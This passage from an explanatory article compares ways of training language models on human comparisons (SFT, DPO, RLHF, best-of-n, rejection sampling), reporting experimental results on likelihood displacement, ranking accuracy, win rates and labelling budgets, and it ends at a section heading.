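A developer with a set of comparisons could also discard the rejected answers and run SFT on the chosen ones. Suppose the 70/30 model writes two answers to each prompt. Both will be careful 49 per cent of the time, and only one will be careful 42 per cent of the time. If labellers choose the careful answer in 80 per cent of the mixed pairs, 82.6 per cent of the chosen answers will be careful (49 + 0.8 × 42). SFT on those answers would raise the model's share of careful answers from 70 to about 83 per cent. A second round with new answers and comparisons would raise it to about 91 per cent.

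This method uses comparisons to select better demonstrations. It doesn't train the model to make rejected answers less likely, so the model can't learn from it which features of a chosen answer made it better. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several pretrained models on chosen answers alone. The models became hardly any better at giving the chosen answer in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one.

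Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without training the policy. For each request, the policy writes n answers, and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. If careful answers always score higher than careless ones, the 70/30 model gives a careless answer only when all n are careless. The share of careful answers is then 1 − 0.3ⁿ, which is 91 per cent for two samples and 99 per cent for four. Because the policy doesn't improve, the developer has to pay for the extra samples on every request.

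Best-of-n also depends heavily on what the model can already do, because it can't make any answer more than n times as probable. With 16 samples, a good answer that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts reaches the user about 1.6 per cent of the time. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses the term "coverage" for the requirement that the reference policy give enough probability to high-reward answers.

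Best-of-n changes the distribution over answers without changing any parameters, and KL divergence can measure how far that distribution is from the reference policy. Researchers often calculate it as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.84 for 16 samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula can be far from the true value. In the 70/30 example, the divergence cannot exceed ln(1/0.7), or 0.36, because best-of-n can at most make every answer careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that reinforcement learning required a larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, which makes KL divergence a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

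A softer version of best-of-n picks among the n answers at random but favours those with higher scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that this method's results approach the optimum π* as n grows, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A developer could therefore get roughly the same distribution of answers by training or by sampling more, if the reference policy already produces good answers often enough.

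Rejection sampling makes the gain permanent by running SFT on the winning answers. Some researchers also use the term for best-of-n, but Lambert uses it only for the procedure that includes fine-tuning. A developer can repeat the procedure with the improved model. Like SFT on chosen answers, rejection sampling never directly lowers the probability of a bad answer. It also gives an answer that wins narrowly the same weight in training as one that wins easily.

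| Method | Separate reward model | New answers from the model | Pushes bad answers down | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes | Throughout training | Yes | The policy can exploit errors in the reward model, and training is costly |
| DPO | No | None during training | Yes | It controls the gap between two answers, not the probability of either |
| SFT on chosen answers | No | None during training | No | It copies faults in the chosen answers |
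| Best-of-n | Yes | n for every request | Only filters them out | It can't find answers the model rarely writes |
| Rejection sampling | Yes | Before each round of SFT | No | It ignores what the losing answers show |

All five methods work best when they start from a model that already follows instructions. For DPO's reference policy, Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that generated the compared answers. If that model isn't available, as often happens with public datasets, they first run SFT on the preferred answers to create a substitute.

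### Chosen answers can become less probable

DPO's loss depends only on how the ratio of two answers' probabilities has changed from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, and training reduces these to 0.2 and 0.01. The chosen answer was 4 times as probable as the rejected one and is now 20 times as probable. With β at 0.5, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.37, even though the model now gives the chosen answer half as often. The probability of all other answers, which the labeller never saw, has risen from 0.5 to 0.79.

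Researchers have often observed such falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and reproduced it in the simplest possible setting, DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

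They attribute this to how the model represents words. Its final layer stores a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. The DPO update moves the model in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes much of what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning, and what remains may point towards "Yes". Razin and colleagues also found that displacement in longer answers was worst when the model represented the chosen and rejected answers similarly.

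Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chatbot from Meta, to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a test of such requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing the pairs whose two answers the model represented most similarly prevented the fall, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss to support the chosen answers.

*From r to Q* offers a different explanation, in which some decline in the log-probabilities of chosen answers is inevitable. The average of ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)] over answers that the reference policy would write is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. Many developers create the reference policy by running SFT on the chosen answers, so those answers are typical of what it writes, and their log-probabilities should fall on average. In the paper's experiment, the implicit rewards of chosen answers fell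 when the model had gone through SFT first, but stayed above zero when it had not. This can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had not gone through SFT.

Displacement does little harm if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, such as a rewording of the chosen one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several earlier studies found DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Few answers are correct in those fields, so probability that moves away from a correct answer is likely to end up on a wrong one.

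Longer training makes the problem worse. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63 per cent kept losing it in each of the next three. The team then had GPT-4 compare the trained model's summaries with the original model's. They also tested SquaredPO, their variant of DPO, which in effect increases β for a chosen answer as its probability falls.

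| Epochs of training | Win rate of DPO against the original model | Win rate of SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

The variant prevented the damage, but neither method improved much on the original model, and stopping DPO after one epoch would have worked about as well. The win rates also come from one model and one dataset. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found more generally that win rates can fall under DPO and similar methods as the policy moves away from the reference model, even though these methods have no separate reward model to exploit.

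A simpler remedy is to add the SFT loss on chosen answers to the DPO loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that chosen answers largely kept their probability under a combined loss like this, but it didn't test whether they would have lost it without the SFT term. It also cites a comparison of 20 variants of DPO, none of which beat the original once the researcher corrected for the number of tests. So displacement happens and is sometimes dangerous, but preventing it doesn't reliably produce a better model.

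### Wrong rankings that survive training

Chen and colleagues found that models trained on comparisons often fail to give the chosen answer in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. On several common datasets, models tuned with DPO or RLHF ranked fewer than 60 per cent of pairs correctly. On one set of comparisons, after an adjustment for length, Zephyr 7B (tuned with DPO) got 54 per cent right and Llama 2 7B Chat (tuned with RLHF) got 53 per cent. The team calculated that perfect optimisation would typically have given about 97 per cent.

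The team then tracked how the rankings changed during DPO training. When the loss on unseen comparisons was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that a 2.8-billion-parameter model had originally ranked wrongly. The loss fell mostly because training widened the gap in pairs that were already in the right order.

The reason is that DPO measures change relative to the reference policy, which may strongly favour the rejected answer. Suppose two answers have 200 tokens each, and the reference policy gives the rejected answer's tokens log-probabilities that are higher by 0.2 on average, for a total gap of 40. With β at 0.1, DPO's loss on this pair must fall from 0.69 to 0.018 before the two answers are equally probable. At that point, the implicit rewards predict that 98 per cent of people would prefer the chosen answer. If only 80 per cent do, the ideal policy still gives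 the rejected answer a higher probability.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, prove that this happens whenever the reference policy's gap in favour of the worse answer is larger than the score difference divided by β. They conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the gap is smaller. But Z cancels from the DPO derivation whatever the size of the gap, so with ideal data and a policy that can take any form, both methods still have the same optimum, and the problem is that this optimum can prefer the worse answer.

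Poor rankings are only a limited sign of poor answers, because people judge the answers a model writes, and it may be unlikely to write either answer in a given pair. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. They suspect that pushing the probabilities of the two answers further apart eventually damages abilities the model gained in pretraining. They suggest using better reference policies, or versions of DPO that collect comparisons on the model's latest answers.

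A separate problem can arise even with unlimited comparisons and no labelling mistakes. The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, but a real model's parameters tie the probabilities of different answers together. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true scores are 2, 3 and 1. The policy starts by giving each answer a probability of one third. It has a single parameter, and raising that parameter makes A more probable and B less probable.

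If most of the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises the parameter so that A becomes more probable than C. This also makes B, the best answer, less probable. If the probabilities become 0.51 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.31 for C, the average score falls from 2 to about 1.88, so training on correct comparisons has made the policy worse. RLHF avoids this because its reward model is a separate network, which can learn the right scores for all three answers from the same comparisons. Reinforcement learning then lowers the parameter, which raises the average score. A large language model is far more flexible than this one-parameter policy, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often it does in practice.

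## Head-to-head results

Few well-controlled experiments have tested whether people prefer the answers of models trained on comparisons to those of models trained on demonstrations. One reason, according to *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a study of SFT datasets, is that each preference-based method needs data in its own form, so changing the method usually means changing the data too. In 2024 Chaudhari and colleagues found no comprehensive comparison of how RLHF and SFT improve with scale. Up to 2023, researchers mostly tested whether comparisons improve a model that has already learned from demonstrations. Since then, several teams have compared the two approaches while holding the data or the budget fixed.

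### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on Reddit posts and the short summaries their authors had added. Labellers then made about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, which the team used for RLHF. In the evaluation, labellers chose between a model's summary and the one by the post's author. They chose the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters 61 per cent of the time, but those of an SFT model ten times as large only 43 per cent of the time.

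The two models were compared separately with the same baseline. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, these results imply that people would prefer the small RLHF model's summary to the large SFT model's about 67 per cent of the time.

Part of the advantage came from length, because the RLHF models learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. When the team adjusted for length, the preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries over the Reddit authors' own fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65 per cent. Length explained about a third of the gap between that model and an SFT model of the same size. Labellers also scored the summaries on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The RLHF model did better on all four, especially coverage, and got full marks for overall quality on 45 per cent of its summaries, against 20 per cent for the SFT model.

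The team then tested the models on news articles, which they had not been fine-tuned to summarise. The RLHF model did much better than the SFT model trained on the same Reddit posts. It almost matched a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, even though its summaries were about half as long. However, the news summaries used for fine-tuning were not very good, since labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary.

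The Reddit summaries were not a high standard either. The people who wrote them were not trying to teach a model, and Wu and colleagues later observed that many of the summaries describe the post badly. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that the fair baseline would be an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, which they could not afford to collect after using thousands of labeller hours on comparisons. Their experiment shows that learning from careful comparisons by trained labellers works better than imitating casual writers, but not whether it works better than imitating summaries written by those same labellers.

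### Equal numbers of labels

Wu and colleagues ran the missing test the following year, in their project on summarising novels. The same trained labellers wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons. They trained three SFT models with 6 billion parameters, on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations of how to summarise a passage. They then sampled pairs of summaries from each of the first two models, collected about as many comparisons as that model had demonstrations, and ran one round of reinforcement learning.

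| Total labels | All demonstrations | Half demonstrations, half comparisons | Better summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 + 5,000 | About equal |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 + 10,000 | Half and half, by a clear margin |

A comparison was about as useful as a demonstration early on, and considerably more useful later. It also took only about a third as long to make, so the mixed set of 20,000 labels took about as much labour as 13,000 demonstrations. Even at 10,000 labels, where the results were tied, comparisons were more useful per hour of work.

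This is the fairest test of the two kinds of label from the early period, but it has limits. It covers one task, one model size and one round of reinforcement learning. The SFT models generated their summaries at a temperature of 0.6 and the RLHF models at zero, because the team used the setting it thought best for each. More importantly, every RLHF model started with thousands of demonstrations, so the experiment shows which kind of label to collect next, but doesn't show that a developer could have skipped the demonstrations. The training method also changed along with the label, since only the RLHF models were trained on their own summaries.

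On whole books, Wu and colleagues' 175-billion-parameter RLHF models, their largest, clearly beat an SFT model of the same size. The difference was smaller at 6 billion parameters. The RLHF models had more data, but the team helped the SFT models by choosing their temperature on the test books themselves. The SFT model's best-rated summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land*, for example, has two sentences about a woman with breast cancer and leaves out how Obama won the presidency. The RLHF model's best-rated summary starts with the 2008 victory and goes on to healthcare reform, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Neither approach came close to the human average, and more training did not always help. The last RLHF model the team trained, on summarising tasks from all stages of a book, was noticeably worse than the one before.

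### General instructions

Ouyang and colleagues went beyond summaries and tested the InstructGPT models on prompts from OpenAI customers whose requests they had kept out of the training data. GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt did better, SFT did better still, and RLHF did best. At 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the SFT model's 73 per cent of the time, to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time and to those of GPT-3 with worked examples 71 per cent of the time. (Win rates from separate sets of comparisons need not be consistent, so the margin over GPT-3 with worked examples can be smaller than the margin over SFT, even though SFT ranked higher.) Labellers even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

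The relevant figure for this claim is the 73 per cent, which reflects a large improvement from adding RLHF and many more labels to SFT.

The same study also compared different sets of demonstrations. The team fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's collection of tasks and another on about a million from T0's. The FLAN copy won only 30 per cent of the time against the SFT model, which had learned from about 13,000 prompts, and the T0 copy won 27 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues think this is mainly because the two collections consist largely of tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18 per cent of what customers wanted, while brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57 per cent. The SFT model beat the FLAN copy by nearly as much as InstructGPT beat the SFT model, so choosing the right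 demonstrations can evidently matter about as much as adding comparisons.

After RLHF, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The team recovered much of the loss by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, which hardly affected labellers' preferences.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar comparison using an openly available model, LLaMA 7B, and gave more of the intermediate results. The team first ran SFT on 10,000 of Alpaca's examples. Crowd workers then compared two of the resulting model's answers to each of 10,000 further prompts, for about $3,000. The team used these comparisons in several ways, and crowd workers judged the final models on 805 instructions against DaVinci003, the OpenAI model that LIMA had also been compared with.

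| Training of LLaMA 7B | Comparisons used | Win rate against DaVinci003 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.5% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 0 | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 0 | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000, then SFT on the preferred answers | 10,000 | 37.9% |
| SFT on 10,000, then rejection sampling | 10,000 | 45.7% |
| SFT on 10,000, then best of 1,024 | 10,000 | 50.7% |
| SFT on 10,000, then RLHF | 10,000 | 55.1% |

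The first 10,000 Alpaca examples produced most of the improvement. Another 42,000 produced none, while reinforcement learning on 10,000 comparisons added nearly 11 points. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which comparisons helped after more demonstrations had stopped helping. The Alpaca result is weaker evidence about human demonstrations, though, because a model wrote the examples, and better ones might have kept helping for longer.

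Length also complicates these results. The crowd workers liked longer answers, and the methods that learned from comparisons produced them. The RLHF version of LLaMA 7B did slightly better than ChatGPT, which won 52.9 per cent of its contests against DaVinci003. But the team had prompted ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. In a related test with no such limit and a model as judge, ChatGPT won 89 per cent of the time and the RLHF model won 44 per cent.

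### Tasks with one right answer

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, compared how well the two approaches teach models to recognise good answers. They used Anthropic models of between 13 million and 52 billion parameters and, for each task, pairs of a better and a worse answer. They trained one copy of a model to imitate the better answers and another to score the better answer in each pair higher, as a reward model does. They then ranked new answers by the average log-probability of their tokens under the imitation model, or by the other model's score.

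On tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as ranking summaries, the scoring model did much better than the imitation model, and its lead often grew with model size. On tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, the two did about equally well. In one such task, Askell and colleagues took Python functions from public code, had models write new versions, and tested which versions worked. A scoring model trained on working and broken versions was little better at picking out working code than a model trained only to imitate the working ones. The researchers caution that their imitation models were unusually strong on this task because they had already been trained on a lot of Python.

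One proposed reason for the difference is that human answers range from poor to excellent. A developer who relies on imitation must either discard all but the best answers or train the model to copy mediocre ones, whereas a scoring model can learn from every pair.

The evidence for dividing tasks this way is only suggestive. Only three of the nine tasks counted as ranked, and one of them, a common-sense test called HellaSwag, has a single designated answer to each question. Recognising a good answer is also different from writing one. The imitation model was at a disadvantage in ranking answers because its log-probabilities were never meant to measure quality.

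A small experiment supports the division in the opposite case. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. For DPO, they used the correct label as the chosen answer and the incorrect one as the rejected answer.

| Training | Accuracy |
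|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

They ran each version once, so differences this small mean little. The more interesting result is that DPO needed no SFT beforehand. Feng and Yang attribute this to the similarity between the two training signals, and the algebra bears them out. With only two possible answers, the rejected one has probability 1 − p if the chosen one has probability p. The DPO loss they give, which leaves out the reference policy, is then

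−ln σ(β ln [p / (1 − p)])

When β is 1, σ converts the log-odds back to p, so the loss becomes −ln p, which is the SFT loss. The experiment used a β of 0.2, so its two losses had different shapes, but both push p towards 1. With only two possible answers, a demonstration that "yes" is right already implies that "no" is wrong, so a comparison adds no information. A comparison can add information only when there are many possible answers and the demonstration doesn't show which of the others are nearly as good.

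### Generalisation and variety

Stiennon and colleagues' test on news articles suggested that RLHF might carry over to new material better than SFT. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues tested this directly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-n sampling on how well the models handled prompts unlike their training data and how varied their outputs were. RLHF generalised better than SFT but reduced the variety of the outputs.

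The loss of variety is to be expected from the optimum that RLHF aims for. Suppose a model can tell ten jokes, each with a probability of 10 per cent, and people prefer one of them to any of the others 60 per cent of the time. Its score is then higher by ln 1.5. With β at 0.1, the optimum multiplies its odds against each of the others by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the model tells that joke 87 per cent of the time, even though people only mildly preferred it. After SFT on jokes from the same people, the model would still have told all ten.

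*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* mentions a real case close to this example, the common observation that ChatGPT seems to know only a handful of jokes. It also distinguishes the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently, so SFT isn't neutral either. Chaudhari and colleagues add that RLHF can damage calibration, the match between the probabilities a model assigns and how often it is right.

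Whether a higher win rate is worth the loss of variety depends on the use. Someone who asks for one summary of a contract loses nothing if the model would write almost the same summary again. But a model that keeps giving similar answers is less useful to someone who wants twenty ideas for a story, or to a developer who plans to generate many answers and pick the best. Win rates on single answers don't measure this loss.

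### Learning from two weak answers

The experiments so far changed the data and the training method together. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) kept the data fixed. They took a public set of answers from various models and removed every answer written by a model roughly as good as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or better. They trained two Llama chatbots on what remained, with either SFT on the better answer in each pair or DPO on both answers. The scores are averages over eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar skills.

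| Model | Before | SFT on the better answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT made both models worse, as one would expect when a stronger model imitates a weaker one. DPO made them slightly better, although both answers in each pair were worse than the model's own. Geng and colleagues conclude that the difference in quality between two answers, which they call the delta, can be enough to improve a model even if both are poor.

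One experiment compared SFT and DPO by counting the bold section headings in each answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used about 5.9 per answer before training. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81, with nearly every word a heading of its own. Reversing the preference lowered the number to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it at about 6. DPO trained the model to add more headings, far beyond the number in any example. This made the text unreadable, but the same effect is useful when the preferred answers show better reasoning.

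In another test, training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3B model raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. From the same starting point, SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the preference reversed lowered it to 63.2. These changes are small, but the drop under reversed preferences rules out the possibility that DPO would have helped regardless of which answers were preferred.

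The largest effect came from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model that had been through SFT but no preference training. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed it, had already built a DPO dataset for it from the answers of much stronger models, which GPT-4o judged at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced this dataset with pairs that always ranked the answer of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model above that of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The average score over 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4 with the Qwen pairs and to 63.0 with the original dataset. DPO with the 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the chosen ones also helped more than SFT on a 72-billion-parameter model's answers, though Tülu had already been through SFT on strong demonstrations and may have had little left to gain from more.

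A proof for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, shows how a student model can improve by learning from comparisons between two teachers weaker than itself. The proof treats each model as an arrow and measures its quality by the cosine of its angle to the ideal arrow, so 1 is perfect. If the student scores 0.8 and the teachers score 0.5 and 0.3, imitating the better teacher pulls the student towards 0.5. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's answers to the other's moves it along the difference between the teachers' arrows. The part of this difference that points towards the ideal is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is positive however bad the teachers are, as long as the preferred one is better. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. If there are many dimensions, these are mostly unrelated to the student's own errors, so the student improves as long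 as training stops before it absorbs too many of them.

Tülu got worse when Geng and colleagues trained it to prefer answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter versions. The probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers fell during training. The researchers suspect that making a rejected answer less likely does harm when that answer is much better than the model being trained could write.

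*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that the quality of the chosen answers largely determines how well DPO works, and that the rejected answers matter less. In one experiment, the researchers paired a fixed set of high-quality chosen answers with the model's own current outputs as the rejected ones. The results were very close to those of plain SFT on the chosen answers.

The DPO update suggests why. If the rejected answers are random samples from the policy, the term that pushes them down averages to zero, because

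Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

Only the SFT term is left. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, when DPO gives every pair the same weight.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Geng and colleagues also found that improving the chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the model's own, and that improving them further added little. Their gains came from pairs in which the two answers differed consistently, usually because one came from a larger model. Pairing excellent answers with whatever the model happens to write is closer to training on demonstrations, so it isn't surprising that the results are similar.

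### Splitting a fixed budget

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, used over 1,000 training runs to revisit Wu and colleagues' question of which label to buy next. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and some smaller models on between 100 and 20,000 examples, varying how the examples were split between SFT and DPO. The four tasks were summarising, general helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics. Within each task, the SFT and DPO data came from the same kind of source, either people or models.

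Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. Above that, the best mixtures usually contained more preference pairs than demonstrations, often three times as many. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000, three quarters of them demonstrations. This agrees with the pattern in Wu and colleagues' experiment, which used older models and reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

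DPO without SFT did poorly, especially in mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 answers by hand and saw that the untuned Llama model often replied to a mathematics problem with a bare number or phrase. DPO measures every change against that model, so it tends to limit how far the trained model adopts the step-by-step style that the preferred answers share. Spending less than a tenth of the budget on SFT first fixed the problem and raised scores on mathematics tests by 15 to 20 per cent. Lowering β also helped a little.

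The team first assumed that every example cost the same, then varied the costs. From published figures, they estimated that a human demonstration costs $0.50 to $1 and a human comparison about $0.67. At that ratio, and at most others they tried, they still recommended a little SFT followed by mostly preference data. SFT was the better purchase only if a demonstration cost much less than a comparison.

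Smaller studies show the same pattern less clearly. In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), DPO alone did not beat SFT on OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, but it helped when added after SFT. In many of the training pairs neither answer was clearly safer, and the researchers could make only one pass through the data. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports results for teams that built their own SFT and preference data. On 100 prompts written by others, one team's model with DPO after SFT won 40 comparisons against the SFT-only version and lost 22, with the rest tied. Another team's won 9 and lost 11, and on most of the remaining prompts the judges called a tie or failed both answers. SFT had already greatly improved that second team's model on the team's own prompts, where it beat the untuned model by 64 per cent to 2.

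Developers can also buy preference pairs made by other models. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model-made pairs at equal cost, pricing a human example at $1.30 and a model-made one at one or two cents. At budgets up to $1,000, the model-made pairs did at least as well as every human dataset tested. At $13,000, human data overtook them on helpfulness for two of the three models, but never on summaries. Every model went through SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO, so the results don't show whether demonstrations would have been a better purchase. Training on a small dataset can also make a model worse. With 230 human examples, Qwen2.5 7B's win rate on summaries fell from 41 to 20 per cent, and it took about 6,000 examples to recover.

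### Data, objective and sampling

Wu and colleagues' test remains the best evidence on how the kind of human data affects results, because the same people produced equal numbers of demonstrations and comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues' runs support its result on summaries and helpfulness, where the labels also came from people. In both studies, though, the training objective changed along with the kind of data.

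Geng and colleagues isolated the effect of the training objective. SFT and DPO learned from the same fixed answers, no person compared them, and the models generated no new answers during training, yet SFT made the models worse and DPO improved them. Much of DPO's advantage in their experiments must therefore come from the contrast between two answers, regardless of who or what supplies it.

The value of sampling is harder to measure, but Dubois and colleagues' table allows a rough estimate. SFT on the preferred answers and rejection sampling used the same 10,000 comparisons and the same SFT objective, but rejection sampling trained on fresh answers picked by a reward model and did about 8 points better. RLHF, which also used those comparisons and fresh answers, did another 9 points better. The 8 points may partly reflect the value of fresh answers, and the 9 points the value of a better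 objective. Neither figure isolates a single factor, because rejection sampling also chose from many answers instead of two, and reinforcement learning kept sampling from the improving policy.

Sampling temperature may also explain the low score for SFT on the preferred answers. The crowd workers chose between two answers sampled at a temperature of 1, and the better of the two may be worse than what the model writes at 0.7, the temperature used in the final comparison. SFT on preferred answers helped in the earlier example of careful and careless answers, but there the model sampled its answers in the same way before and after training.

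### Judges on both sides

In most of these experiments, people or models chose between two answers both during training and in the final evaluation. RLHF, unlike SFT, trains a model to win such choices. If the judges favor long answers, lists or a confident tone, the RLHF model can learn to produce them, which can raise its win rate without making its answers better.

Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed the problem by also using labellers who had supplied no training data. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the others did, so the model had not simply learned the quirks of a few individuals. But both groups came from the same companies and may have shared the same general tastes. Using a model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, the model that judged the final answers agreed with each of two researchers on 66 to 78 per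 cent of pairs. The researchers agreed with each other on 80 per cent of pairs for helpfulness but only 60 per cent for summaries.

Tests with an answer key avoid the problem of relying on a judge. When Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on their cheap preference pairs, its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges which answer is better, rose from 12.2 to 36.1. Its score rose from 31.2 to 42.6 on a set of difficult mathematics problems and from 66.1 to 69.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but fell from 86.2 to 84.4 on HumanEval, a programming test. AlpacaEval 2, which most resembled the training, showed the biggest gain, but the gain in mathematics was real. Raghavendra and colleagues found that even the best mixture of SFT and DPO improved only modestly on SFT alone in mathematics.

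## Why learning to judge first can help

DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, while RLHF first trains a reward model on them and then trains the policy on its own new answers, scored by the reward model. RLHF has usually produced better models. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is odd. Processing data can't add information about its source, a result in information theory called the data processing inequality, so the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons did. The policy's new answers don't add any either, because the reward model labels them, not a person.

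Some obvious explanations don't show why learning to judge first can help. The reward model has knowledge from pretraining, but so does the policy. Practice can teach a driving program to recover from its own mistakes, but this explanation fits language models less well because they normally can't delete a token they have already written. Developers often make the reward model at least as large as the policy, so the benefit can't generally come from training a smaller network that needs less data.

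Experiments on this puzzle test different ways of using comparative judgements. They don't test those judgements against demonstrations, so we can apply their results to that question only by analogy.

### When the detour changes nothing

Swamy and colleagues first prove that under ideal conditions the detour makes no difference. Any policy can serve as a reward model if an answer's score is its log-probability, ln π(y | x). Let Π be the set of policies that training can choose from, and R the set of scoring functions that a separate reward model can represent. Leaving out the reference policy for now, direct training on comparisons chooses

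π_direct = the π in Π that maximises Σ ln σ(ln π(chosen) − ln π(rejected))

RLHF chooses a reward model and then a policy:

r̂ = the r in R that maximises Σ ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

π_RLHF = the π in Π that maximises E_π[r̂(y)] + H(π)

The sums run over all the comparisons, and E_π is an average over answers sampled from the policy. The entropy, H(π) = −E_π[ln π(y)], is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more answers, and here it replaces the KL penalty.

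The theorem assumes that R contains exactly the functions ln π for the policies in Π, and that training finds the exact optimum each time. Then

π_RLHF = π_direct

The proof is short if each optimum is unique. Direct training and reward modelling maximise the same quantity over the same set of functions, so they find the same function, and r̂(y) = ln π_direct(y). Substituting this into the last step of RLHF gives

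E_π[ln π_direct(y)] − E_π[ln π(y)] = −KL(π‖π_direct)

This reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π_direct. For instance, if direct training would give two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the reward model scores them ln 0.8 and ln 0.2, and reinforcement learning turns those scores back into probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

A second version of the theorem includes the reference policy and shows that RLHF and DPO reach the same result. It also assumes that Π contains the policies that fit the comparisons best out of all possible policies. Both versions hold regardless of the number or variety of comparisons. Neither covers Gopalan and colleagues' three-answer example, because their reward model could represent scores that their one-parameter policy could not.

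### Testing the detour on Reddit summaries

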